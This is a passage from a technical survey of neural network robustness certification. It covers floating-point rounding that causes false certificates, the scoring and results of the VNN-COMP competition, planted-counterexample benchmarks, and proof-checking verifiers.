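In exact arithmetic both sums are 1. Rounding to the nearest number, the usual mode, also gives 0 for the first sum, because 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two floating-point numbers and the rule for ties picks 2⁵³. Rounding up gives 2.

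The result can also depend on precision. Float32 keeps 24 binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

Neural networks mostly compute long sums, and different machines can add up the same network's sums in different ways. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, a standard file format for networks, does not fix the order of operations, and that fast algorithms for the same layer give slightly different outputs.

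These differences are usually tiny. In the two-neuron network with c = 0.6, no value exceeds 3, so float32 rounding changes the margin by less than a millionth, while the smallest margin is 0.1. Rounding can change a label only if the margin is very close to zero or if large intermediate values cancel, as they do in the sums above.

### Rounding inside the certifier

MIPVerify, the certifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, is complete in theory. But the solver it relies on computes in floating point and adds numbers in an order that depends on internal rules, which are often secret in commercial solvers.

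Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the solver MIPVerify uses can lose a decisive term to rounding. The solver then finds no violating input although one exists, and MIPVerify returns "holds". They saw this with two commercial solvers and one open-source one. The certificate is false even for the real-valued function, so this is a failure of soundness, and the method's completeness proof does not prevent it. A very small change to the network's weights avoids the failure they found, but they expect that others exist.

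Other exact methods have the same weakness. SMT solvers can in principle calculate with exact fractions, but those used for neural networks work in floating point to save time. Zombori and colleagues note that *Reluplex* discusses the problem but still uses floating point for efficiency.

Rounding can also make a certified radius slightly too large. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact radius, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. If the computed radius is larger than this distance, some inputs inside it have a different label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such inputs for linear classifiers and for a neural network with a radius from a leading certifier. Some of these inputs really did lie inside the radius, while others only appeared to because the program that measured the distance also rounded.

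### Theoretical and practical soundness

A certifier that computes without error can still be wrong about the deployed program. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees, which apply the usual notion of soundness to different functions. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-valued output, even though the certifier itself computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs, including on hardware where the order of operations can change between runs.

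Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so each step's interval contains the exact result. Whether the interval also contains the program's result depends on how the program computes:

- **Same order, same precision:** the interval contains the program's result, whichever way the program rounds. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a result that lies between the exact bounds before rounding also lies between the outward-rounded bounds afterwards.
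- **Same order, higher precision in the program:** the interval still contains the result, provided nothing overflows. Every float32 number is also a float64 number, so rounding outward in float32 moves a bound at least as far as rounding in float64 can move the result.
- **Different order:** the interval may miss the result. If the certifier computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, it gets the interval from 1 to 1. A program that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0.
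- **Lower precision in the program:** the interval may miss the result even if the order is the same. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, a float64 certifier again gets the interval from 1 to 1, and a float32 program outputs 0.

In the last two cases, the certifier bounds the real-valued function perfectly. More precise arithmetic inside the certifier would not help, and in the precision example the extra precision causes the problem. A float32 certifier would have computed the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

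Zombori and colleagues had already argued that verification should apply to the network as a computer runs it, with any order of addition the hardware might use. Checking every order separately is infeasible, because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a neuron in the first layer of an ordinary MNIST network adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes practical soundness much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

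A cruder bound covers all orders at once. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding to the nearest number, which is 2⁻⁵³ for float64. In any order, each of n numbers passes through at most n − 1 additions, so the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · (sum of the absolute values)

For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, this bound is about 4, so the program's result must lie roughly between −3 and 5, a wide interval that contains both 0 and 1.

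Zombori et al. and Szász et al. each tested certifiers on networks designed to exploit rounding, and every certifier issued false certificates. This matters most when the person submitting a network has a reason to deceive the certifier, for example because an authority requires a certificate before the network can be sold.

### Certificates that leave some slack

A complete certifier approves an input even if its smallest margin is barely above zero, so a small rounding error can make the certificate false. Jia and Rinard (2020) used this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* to find false certificates from two certifiers. According to a later account, they searched for inputs almost exactly ε from a decision boundary. Incomplete certifiers usually underestimate robustness, so one might expect them to leave enough room for rounding errors.

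The randomized smoothing theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, but rounding can leave traces of the original input in its noisy copies. Suppose the input is a single float32 number. If it is 0, a noisy copy is the noise itself, which can in principle be any float32 number. If it is 1, every noisy copy between 0 and 0.5 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, because the noise that produces it lies between −1 and −0.5, where float32 numbers have that spacing. Most float32 numbers between 0 and 0.5 are not such multiples, so a base classifier could tell many copies of 0 from copies of 1. Its votes could then change more between the two inputs than the theorem allows.

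*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case where the certified radius is 1.26 but there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. The paper also produces false certificates for CIFAR-10. Its repaired method needs only a source of fair coin flips and takes about as long as ordinary smoothing when the inputs have a limited set of values, as stored images do. On the image classifiers tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the ordinary ones, so rounding probably had little effect on those classifiers.

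In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked the same question about certifiers that compare the margin with L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. L is usually much larger than the margin's actual slope near the input. The test used a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

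A search found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same networks ran in float16, the false certificates were at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. Murray searched for images with 8-bit pixels that would refute a certificate at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, and found none.

The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights. Altered versions of the three networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier gave almost the same results for them as for the originals. Yet the search refuted the certificates of 24 MNIST test images (0.25% of those certified), 204 from Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 from CIFAR-10 (7.9%), all at the usual radii.

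Manino and colleagues write that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. As evidence, they cite studies of inputs chosen to lie almost on a boundary and of networks designed to deceive. Murray's experiment suggests that false certificates are rare for ordinary float32 networks and ordinary pictures, but it covers only three networks, and the search was not exhaustive.

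### Adding rounding to a Lipschitz certificate

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Two almost equal inputs can fall on either side of a rounding threshold, and the outputs then differ by a fixed step, however close the inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the real-valued margin m and bounds separately how far the computed margin m̂ can be from m. Let E₀ be this bound at the input x, and E₁ a bound that holds for every input within ε of x. For any such input x′,

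m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − L·ε − E₁

The certifier returns "holds" only if the last expression is positive for every competing class. If the computed margin is 0.50 and L·ε is 0.45, the two error bounds must add up to less than 0.05.

To find the error bounds, the certifier works through the layers. If the values entering a layer are off by at most D, those leaving it are off by at most

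αD + β

Here α is roughly the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The formula for β holds for any order of addition. It assumes that no number overflows, so the certifier has to prove this for each layer before using the bound there.

These are worst-case bounds, and the real error is usually much smaller. Before deployment, the certifier can run the network in float64 at the input x, measure how far the float32 values are from the float64 ones, and add the small error bound for float64. The float64 run also gives tighter limits on the size of the values across the ball. The table shows how much certified accuracy each version loses.

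| Network | ε | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

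With the worst-case bounds, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one point. The gap comes mainly from the length of the inputs relative to the radius ε, because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, whereas L·ε grows with ε. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for that EMNIST network. Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss in certified inputs under the worst-case bounds rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, and measurements recovered about four-fifths of the loss.

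The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, but it certifies nothing in float16. A first-layer neuron for CIFAR-10 adds 3,072 products, and each rounding in float16 can change a value by up to one part in 2,048, so the worst-case error can exceed the sum of the products' absolute values. Many accelerators are optimized for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, where protection against rounding matters most and certificates are hardest to obtain.

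The proof assumes that the hardware follows the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, rounds to the nearest representable number and keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow replaces them with zero in float32, so Murray ran the networks with a simpler program. An extension of the theory covers this replacement, but the proof assistant that checked the rest of the theory has not checked the extension. The theory does not cover operations that a graphics card fuses into one step.

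### Outward rounding

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in a certifier's own arithmetic, but it requires hardware and software that let the certifier choose the rounding direction. PyTorch, the library many certifiers use, does not offer this choice. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the certifier PyRAT therefore has a rounding guarantee on a CPU but not on a GPU.

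The certifier JET controls the rounding direction on a GPU. It narrows the interval of each neuron by passing bounds forwards and backwards through the network, and it splits intervals when this is not enough. It avoids mixed-integer solvers, which could reintroduce rounding errors. In preliminary tests on one benchmark from the 2025 verification competition, several leading certifiers gave unsound results, while JET's results were sound. But JET stops splitting once a box is narrower than 10⁻⁶, so it can return "unknown". Its intervals guarantee only theoretical soundness unless the deployed program uses the same order of operations as JET and at least the same precision.

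DeepPoly can also allow for the deployed program's rounding at each operation. In Murray's tests, GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, lost no certified accuracy when it did this in float64. In float32, its certified accuracy fell from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST. On the four other image networks it fell to at most 0.02%, including on CIFAR-10, where it was 41.26% without the rounding allowance. The allowances compound through the layers and soon exceed the margins.

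This comparison favours Murray's method because the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, but it also favours GPUPoly, which only had to certify a box inside the Euclidean ball. Neither difference explains why GPUPoly's own results collapse once it allows for float32 rounding.

### Encoding the rounding in the proof

A mixed-integer program can encode rounding as well as ReLUs. If a neuron's exact sum s is positive, the encoding can allow any value between s(1 − u) and s(1 + u), plus a small allowance for numbers near zero. A longer sum needs such an allowance for each step, or one larger allowance for all of them. The solver then searches an over-approximation of the running program's possible results, so the encoding can be sound but may raise false alarms.

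FMIPVerify takes this kind of approach, enclosing the rounded values in intervals of real numbers. According to Murray, its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in the table above. The encoding must match the deployed network's number format and cover its order of operations. The solver's own arithmetic must also be safe, or the failure that Zombori and colleagues found in MIPVerify can recur.

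A more exact option is to describe every bit of each operation to an SMT solver. The model then matches the specified arithmetic exactly, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that machine arithmetic takes more computation to solve in practice than real arithmetic, so most researchers use real arithmetic.

### Verifying the C code

Many software verifiers, which prove properties of ordinary programs, can handle floating-point arithmetic. If someone writes a network as a C program, these tools can examine the code that will run, including its order of operations.

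Manino and colleagues illustrate the benefit with SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. For real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. In float32, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof about the real-valued function would not reveal this drop, but a software verifier can find it.

Their benchmark contains 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct answer is known for many of them, either because the program was built to have it or because a computer tried every possible float32 input. On average, eight leading software verifiers gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no verdict in the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

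Some of the programs came from benchmarks for real-valued certifiers. For two of the 208 properties that those certifiers had reported as violated, none of the known counterexamples still broke the property in the C version, so the two were dropped. A counterexample for the real-valued function can therefore be a false alarm for the program.

This approach assumes that the compiler and processor execute the C code as the verifier models it. Functions such as the exponential are particularly difficult because the C standard leaves their exact results to each implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but this barely improved the verifiers' results.

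### Fixed-point networks and fixed order

Many small devices run networks in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents each number as an integer multiple of a fixed step. Adding integers gives the same result in any order unless a sum overflows, so fixed-point addition avoids the problem in the 2⁵³ example. Rounding still occurs when the program multiplies two numbers and shortens the product, but its effect is easier to describe exactly than in floating-point arithmetic.

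*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) translates these operations, as performed on processors that support only integer arithmetic, bit for bit into a mixed-integer program. On most benchmarks, the method solved significantly more problems than bit-level SMT methods, and it took about a tenth of the time on problems both could solve. The certificate depends on the processor using the same word length, rounding rule and overflow handling as the encoding. It also covers only the fixed-point network, whose accuracy may differ from that of the original floating-point network.

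Developers of floating-point networks can avoid the ordering problem by fixing the order of every sum. A certifier that uses the same order with outward rounding, at the same or lower precision, then produces bounds that contain the program's result. Zombori and colleagues suspect that an attacker could exploit any fixed order, but such an attack could work only against a certifier that does not follow that order.

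Fixing the order of additions to match the certificate slows the program, because GPUs add long sums quickly by splitting them among many processors and combining the parts in whatever order suits the hardware. The compiler also must not rearrange the sums, or fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. A software update or a different graphics card can change the order, and the certificate then no longer covers the program.

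## Faulty certifiers: how they are detected and how certifiers are checked

A sound algorithm can still produce false certificates if its implementation has a bug. The triangle relaxation, for example, bounds a ReLU from above by the line u(v − l)/(u − l). Suppose a programmer forgets the l in the numerator, so the program uses uv/(u − l). In the two-neuron network, the upper line for the second neuron then drops from 0.75(x + 1) to 0.75(x + 0.5). At x = 0 this line gives 0.375, but the neuron outputs 0.5. With c = 0.4, the program computes a lower bound of 0.025 for the margin and returns "holds", although the margin at x = 0 is −0.1.

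With c = 0.6 the property is true, and the faulty program proves it with a bound of 0.225. The correct program reaches a bound of only −0.15, so it returns "unknown". The fault therefore looks like an improvement on robust networks, and a developer who tests only on such networks might keep it.

### How the annual competition scores answers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared certifiers every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

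Under the scoring rules in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout. If the organisers could recognise every wrong answer, guessing would raise a tool's expected score only when the guess was more than 93.75% likely to be correct.

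Usually, though, the organisers don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, a tool that returns "violated" has to supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample does violate the property, the tools that returned "holds" were wrong. If it doesn't, the tool that supplied it gets the penalty.

A false "holds" is therefore penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. If other tools find one in only half of such cases, guessing "holds" raises the expected score once confidence exceeds 87.5%. On problems where no other tool can find one, guessing "holds" raises the expected score at any confidence.

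### Results in 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The table covers the 2,699 problems in the regular benchmarks. Its last column counts all remaining problems, so it includes "unknown" answers, timeouts, crashes and problems from benchmarks that a tool did not enter.

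| Tool | Solved | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 257 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 607 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 825 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,103 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 1,205 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,598 |

The organisers scored the results twice because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but not another. The exact check requires the property to fail on the organisers' own machine. The tolerant check also accepts counterexamples that miss by up to one millionth. The "solved" column uses the exact check and includes every additional answer that the tolerant check marks wrong.

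This choice decided who won one of the benchmarks, a set of 200 problems about networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. NNV answered "holds" for 190 problems and α,β-CROWN answered "violated" for 29. These 219 answers cover only 200 problems, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the exact check, both tools earned points for all these answers, and NNV came first. Under the tolerant check, NNV lost 150 points for each of 19 answers and came last with −1,140. Those 19 answers may have come from a statistical method in NNV that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

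A benchmark on classifying sentences had many more contradictions. SobolBox earned points for answering "holds" on 795 of the 1,080 problems and α,β-CROWN for answering "violated" on 647, so they earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 problems. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimization, and answers "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Most of its errors therefore probably come from the method rather than from bugs in the code.

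### Results in July 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the rule changes for 2026. A tolerance can make a true property look false. If the smallest margin is 0.00005, the property holds, but a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept a counterexample. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set, and it counts against other tools only if the property fails without any tolerance when the organisers run the network. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 on the output side still earns full points but does not penalise a tool that answered "holds", so two tools can still be rewarded for opposite answers.

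Thirteen tools took part, with 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Solved | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 642 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | 1,325 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 1,382 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 1,596 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 1,696 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 1,805 |
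| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 1,808 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 1,937 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 2,812 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 2,164 |

The "wrong" column combines false certificates with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't measure soundness directly. Agate is the clearest example, because a late bug garbled the counterexamples in its output files. On a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where 47 of the 186 properties fail, Agate received 46 penalties and correctly proved 85 properties. Most of its 955 answers marked wrong were probably correct verdicts with unusable counterexamples.

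NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose from 5 to 94 between the two competition reports. Both reports list the same version of its code, so unless one listing is a copying error, the increase comes from the new problems and rules rather than from new faults in the code.

Vibecheck came second in the competition with no wrong answers, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, write it over two months. This is good evidence that the tool works on problems like these. It doesn't establish that the code is sound, because the competition only detects a false certificate if somebody finds a counterexample.

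### Why a false "holds" is harder to catch

Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network once on the counterexample that the certifier supplies. The counterexample is invalid if it lies outside the input set or if the property holds there. A "holds" answer comes with no input to test, so refuting it requires finding a violation, which is the problem the certifier was supposed to solve.

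In one 2025 benchmark on object detection, no tool found a counterexample. NNV returned "holds" for 71 of the 72 problems and won the benchmark, ahead of the overall competition winner, α,β-CROWN, with 61. At least ten of NNV's answers were therefore for problems that α,β-CROWN did not prove. The competition did not check whether those answers were correct.

Some benchmarks make such tests nearly impossible. One benchmark uses vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its proposers removed almost all problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound certifiers. In 2024, the certifier Marabou had a fault on vision transformers. It passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no violating input existed when there should have been one. According to Brix and colleagues, the rival α,β-CROWN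 team discovered the fault.

Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them share parts. SuperSimple computes its bounds with the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, and several of the leading tools can call Gurobi. A fault in a shared part could make every tool that uses it wrong in the same way.

Developers can also test the bounds inside a certifier. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the computed values lie within the certifier's bounds. In the example with the missing l, a single run at x = 0 would expose the fault, because the second neuron outputs 0.5 and its supposed upper bound is 0.375. This test finds the fault even with c = 0.6, where the certifier's final answer is correct.

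Testers can also compare a certifier's answers on two networks that compute the same function. ReluSplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to certify. If a certifier answers "violated" for one version and "holds" for the other, one of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Both tests can find faults, but passing them doesn't prove that a certifier has none.

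### SoundnessBench

SoundnessBench plants a counterexample in the network, so there is no need to search for one. It is based on *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024). They choose an input and a second point in the ball around it, and train the network to mislabel the second point. They also train it to resist ordinary attacks in the rest of the ball, so an attack that follows the slope of the margin is unlikely to reach the planted counterexample. The network therefore looks robust but hard to certify, although the correct answer is known to be "violated".

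With this method, Zhou and colleagues found bugs in leading certifiers and also detected bugs that they had inserted on purpose.

The 2025 competition included 50 such problems, on a small network built from standard layers. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every one. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 but returned "holds" for another 12, and CORA found none and returned "holds" for 18. The proposers note that any "holds" result on these problems probably indicates a bug.

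Yet under the exact check, NeuralSAT earned 120 points for its 12 "holds" answers and CORA 180 for its 18. The counterexamples that α,β-CROWN supplied for these problems apparently lay so close to the boundary that they no longer strictly violated the property on the organisers' machine. Under the tolerant check, NeuralSAT's total for the benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth, which would avoid this problem.

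α,β-CROWN's perfect result should be interpreted with some caution, because its team proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples were hidden. A certifier can avoid every penalty by answering "unknown" to all 50 problems. The benchmark would also miss faults in code that its networks never use, such as the code for transformers.

An older benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes both properties known to hold and properties known to be violated. It translates 100 random logical formulas into networks, much as the proof of NP-hardness does, so that a property is violated exactly when its formula has a solution. Half of the formulas have a solution. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems, although NeuralSAT and CORA failed on SoundnessBench that year. SobolBox gave 43 answers, of which 33 were wrong.

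### Proving the bounding rules

Benchmarks test a certifier on particular networks. ProveSound, from *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, instead proves that the certifier's bounding rules are sound for arbitrary networks. The user writes each rule in ConstraintFlow, a small language. ProveSound then builds a symbolic network, in which variables stand for the weights, neuron values and bounds. It assumes that the bounds entering a step are correct and uses an SMT solver to check whether the step can produce incorrect bounds.

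For the faulty upper line, the question is whether there are numbers l < 0 < u and v between l and u such that

ReLU(v) > uv/(u − l)

The solver can return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and v = 1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is ½. The correct line has no counterexample. If v is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at least 0. Otherwise, the ReLU is v and the line exceeds it by l(v − u)/(u − l), which is never negative because l is negative and v is at most u.

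The result covers any number of layers by the chain rule, but the proof has to fix a maximum layer size for rules that sum over a whole layer. Such a rule has one term per neuron, and the solver's formula must be finite.

Each rule needs to be proved only once, and the proof adds no time to certifying a network afterwards. However, the proof covers only the rule as written in ConstraintFlow. If a programmer copies a correct rule into a fast GPU program and omits the l there, ProveSound cannot detect the mistake. The user must also trust the SMT solver and ProveSound's own code, and the proof treats all numbers as exact.

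### Proving the certifier's code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, prove that their certifier's code correctly implements its certification rule. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each part of a program must achieve and a built-in verifier proves that the code achieves it for all inputs. The certifier answers "holds" if the margin exceeds L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant.

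To find L, such a certifier multiplies the operator norms of the layers' weight matrices. The operator norm of a matrix W is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product needs no extra factor for it.

Earlier implementations often estimated this norm by power iteration. The program starts with a vector v of length 1, multiplies it by WᵀW, scales it back to length 1, and repeats. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ is the estimate. But the norm is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1, so the estimate can never exceed it. Power iteration therefore approaches the true norm from below, whereas a sound certifier needs an upper bound.

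The Dafny certifier instead uses Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the operator norm from above. Each round replaces the current matrix W with WᵀW, which squares its operator norm. After k rounds, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm, and then takes the 2ᵏ-th root to undo the squaring. The table compares the two methods for a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.6, 0.8).

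| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.442 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.924 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.995 | 2.001 |

A certifier that stopped power iteration after one round would approve a margin of 1.95 at radius 1, although an input change of length 1 could lower the margin by 2. More rounds make the error small in this example, but if the iteration starts from the vector (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 however many rounds are run. Someone who knows the starting vector could choose weights that cause the same failure. Tobler and colleagues show that earlier implementations can be exploited in some circumstances.

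The Dafny proof covers the calculation of L and the final comparison, but not the program that runs the network and passes the scores to the certifier. Rounding could therefore still cause the false certificates that Murray later found. The user also has to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the statement of what the certifier is supposed to guarantee.

The certifier needs to compute L only once per network. After that, each input takes little more than a subtraction and a comparison per class. Computing L is slow because the program uses exact fractions, and every round of Gram iteration roughly doubles the number of digits in them. A practical program therefore has to round the fractions, and the proof must show that rounding never lowers the bound. Incompleteness is a bigger drawback than slowness, because L is usually so loose that the method is useful mainly for networks trained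 to keep L small.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Fast certifiers such as α,β-CROWN are large and change every year, so proving their code correct would take enormous effort. A proof-producing verifier avoids that work by writing a proof for each "holds" answer, and a much simpler program checks the proof. If a bug makes the verifier wrongly answer "holds", the checker rejects the proof.

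The two-neuron network with c = 0.6 has a short proof of this kind. It assumes that the margin is zero or less somewhere, splits the problem at x = 0, and derives a contradiction on each side:

- **x ≤ 0:** The first neuron outputs 0, so a violation needs b ≥ 0.6. The triangle's upper line gives b ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. Adding half of the inequality x ≤ 0 turns these into 0.6 ≤ 0.5, which is false.
- **x ≥ 0:** Both neurons are active, so a violation needs 0.1 + x ≤ 0. Adding −x ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is also false.

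The proof consists of the split and the multipliers, such as the "half" in the first case. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution has multipliers that produce such a contradiction. Finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the two cases cover the whole input set and that every inequality follows from the network. For the upper line, this means confirming that the second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 when x is between −1 and 0.

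The large program can make rounding errors in the multipliers as long as the checker calculates exactly. Suppose the program writes 0.499 instead of 0.5. The terms in x then no longer cancel, leaving 0.001x, which is at most 0.001 on the input set. The checker therefore gets 0.6 ≤ 0.501, which is still a contradiction. If the original contradiction had been narrower than the error, the checker would have rejected the proof, which is at worst a false alarm.

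Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this method to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases and took only slightly longer than it did without producing them. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) designed a common proof format so that one checker can serve several certifiers, and they proved their checking algorithm correct. Proofs in this format list the splits as a tree of active and inactive neurons.

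An accepted proof establishes one property of one network, so each new property or network needs its own proof. The user no longer has to trust the certifier, but still has to trust the checker's code and the translation of the network and property into inequalities. If the translation swaps two classes, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The proof also assumes the network is computed in exact real arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program has to be analyzed separately.

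The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Each subproblem that branch and bound closes adds a contradiction to the tree, so a certifier that searches for hours may produce a proof that takes a long time to store and check. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "holds" answers, though the organisers named this as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026.
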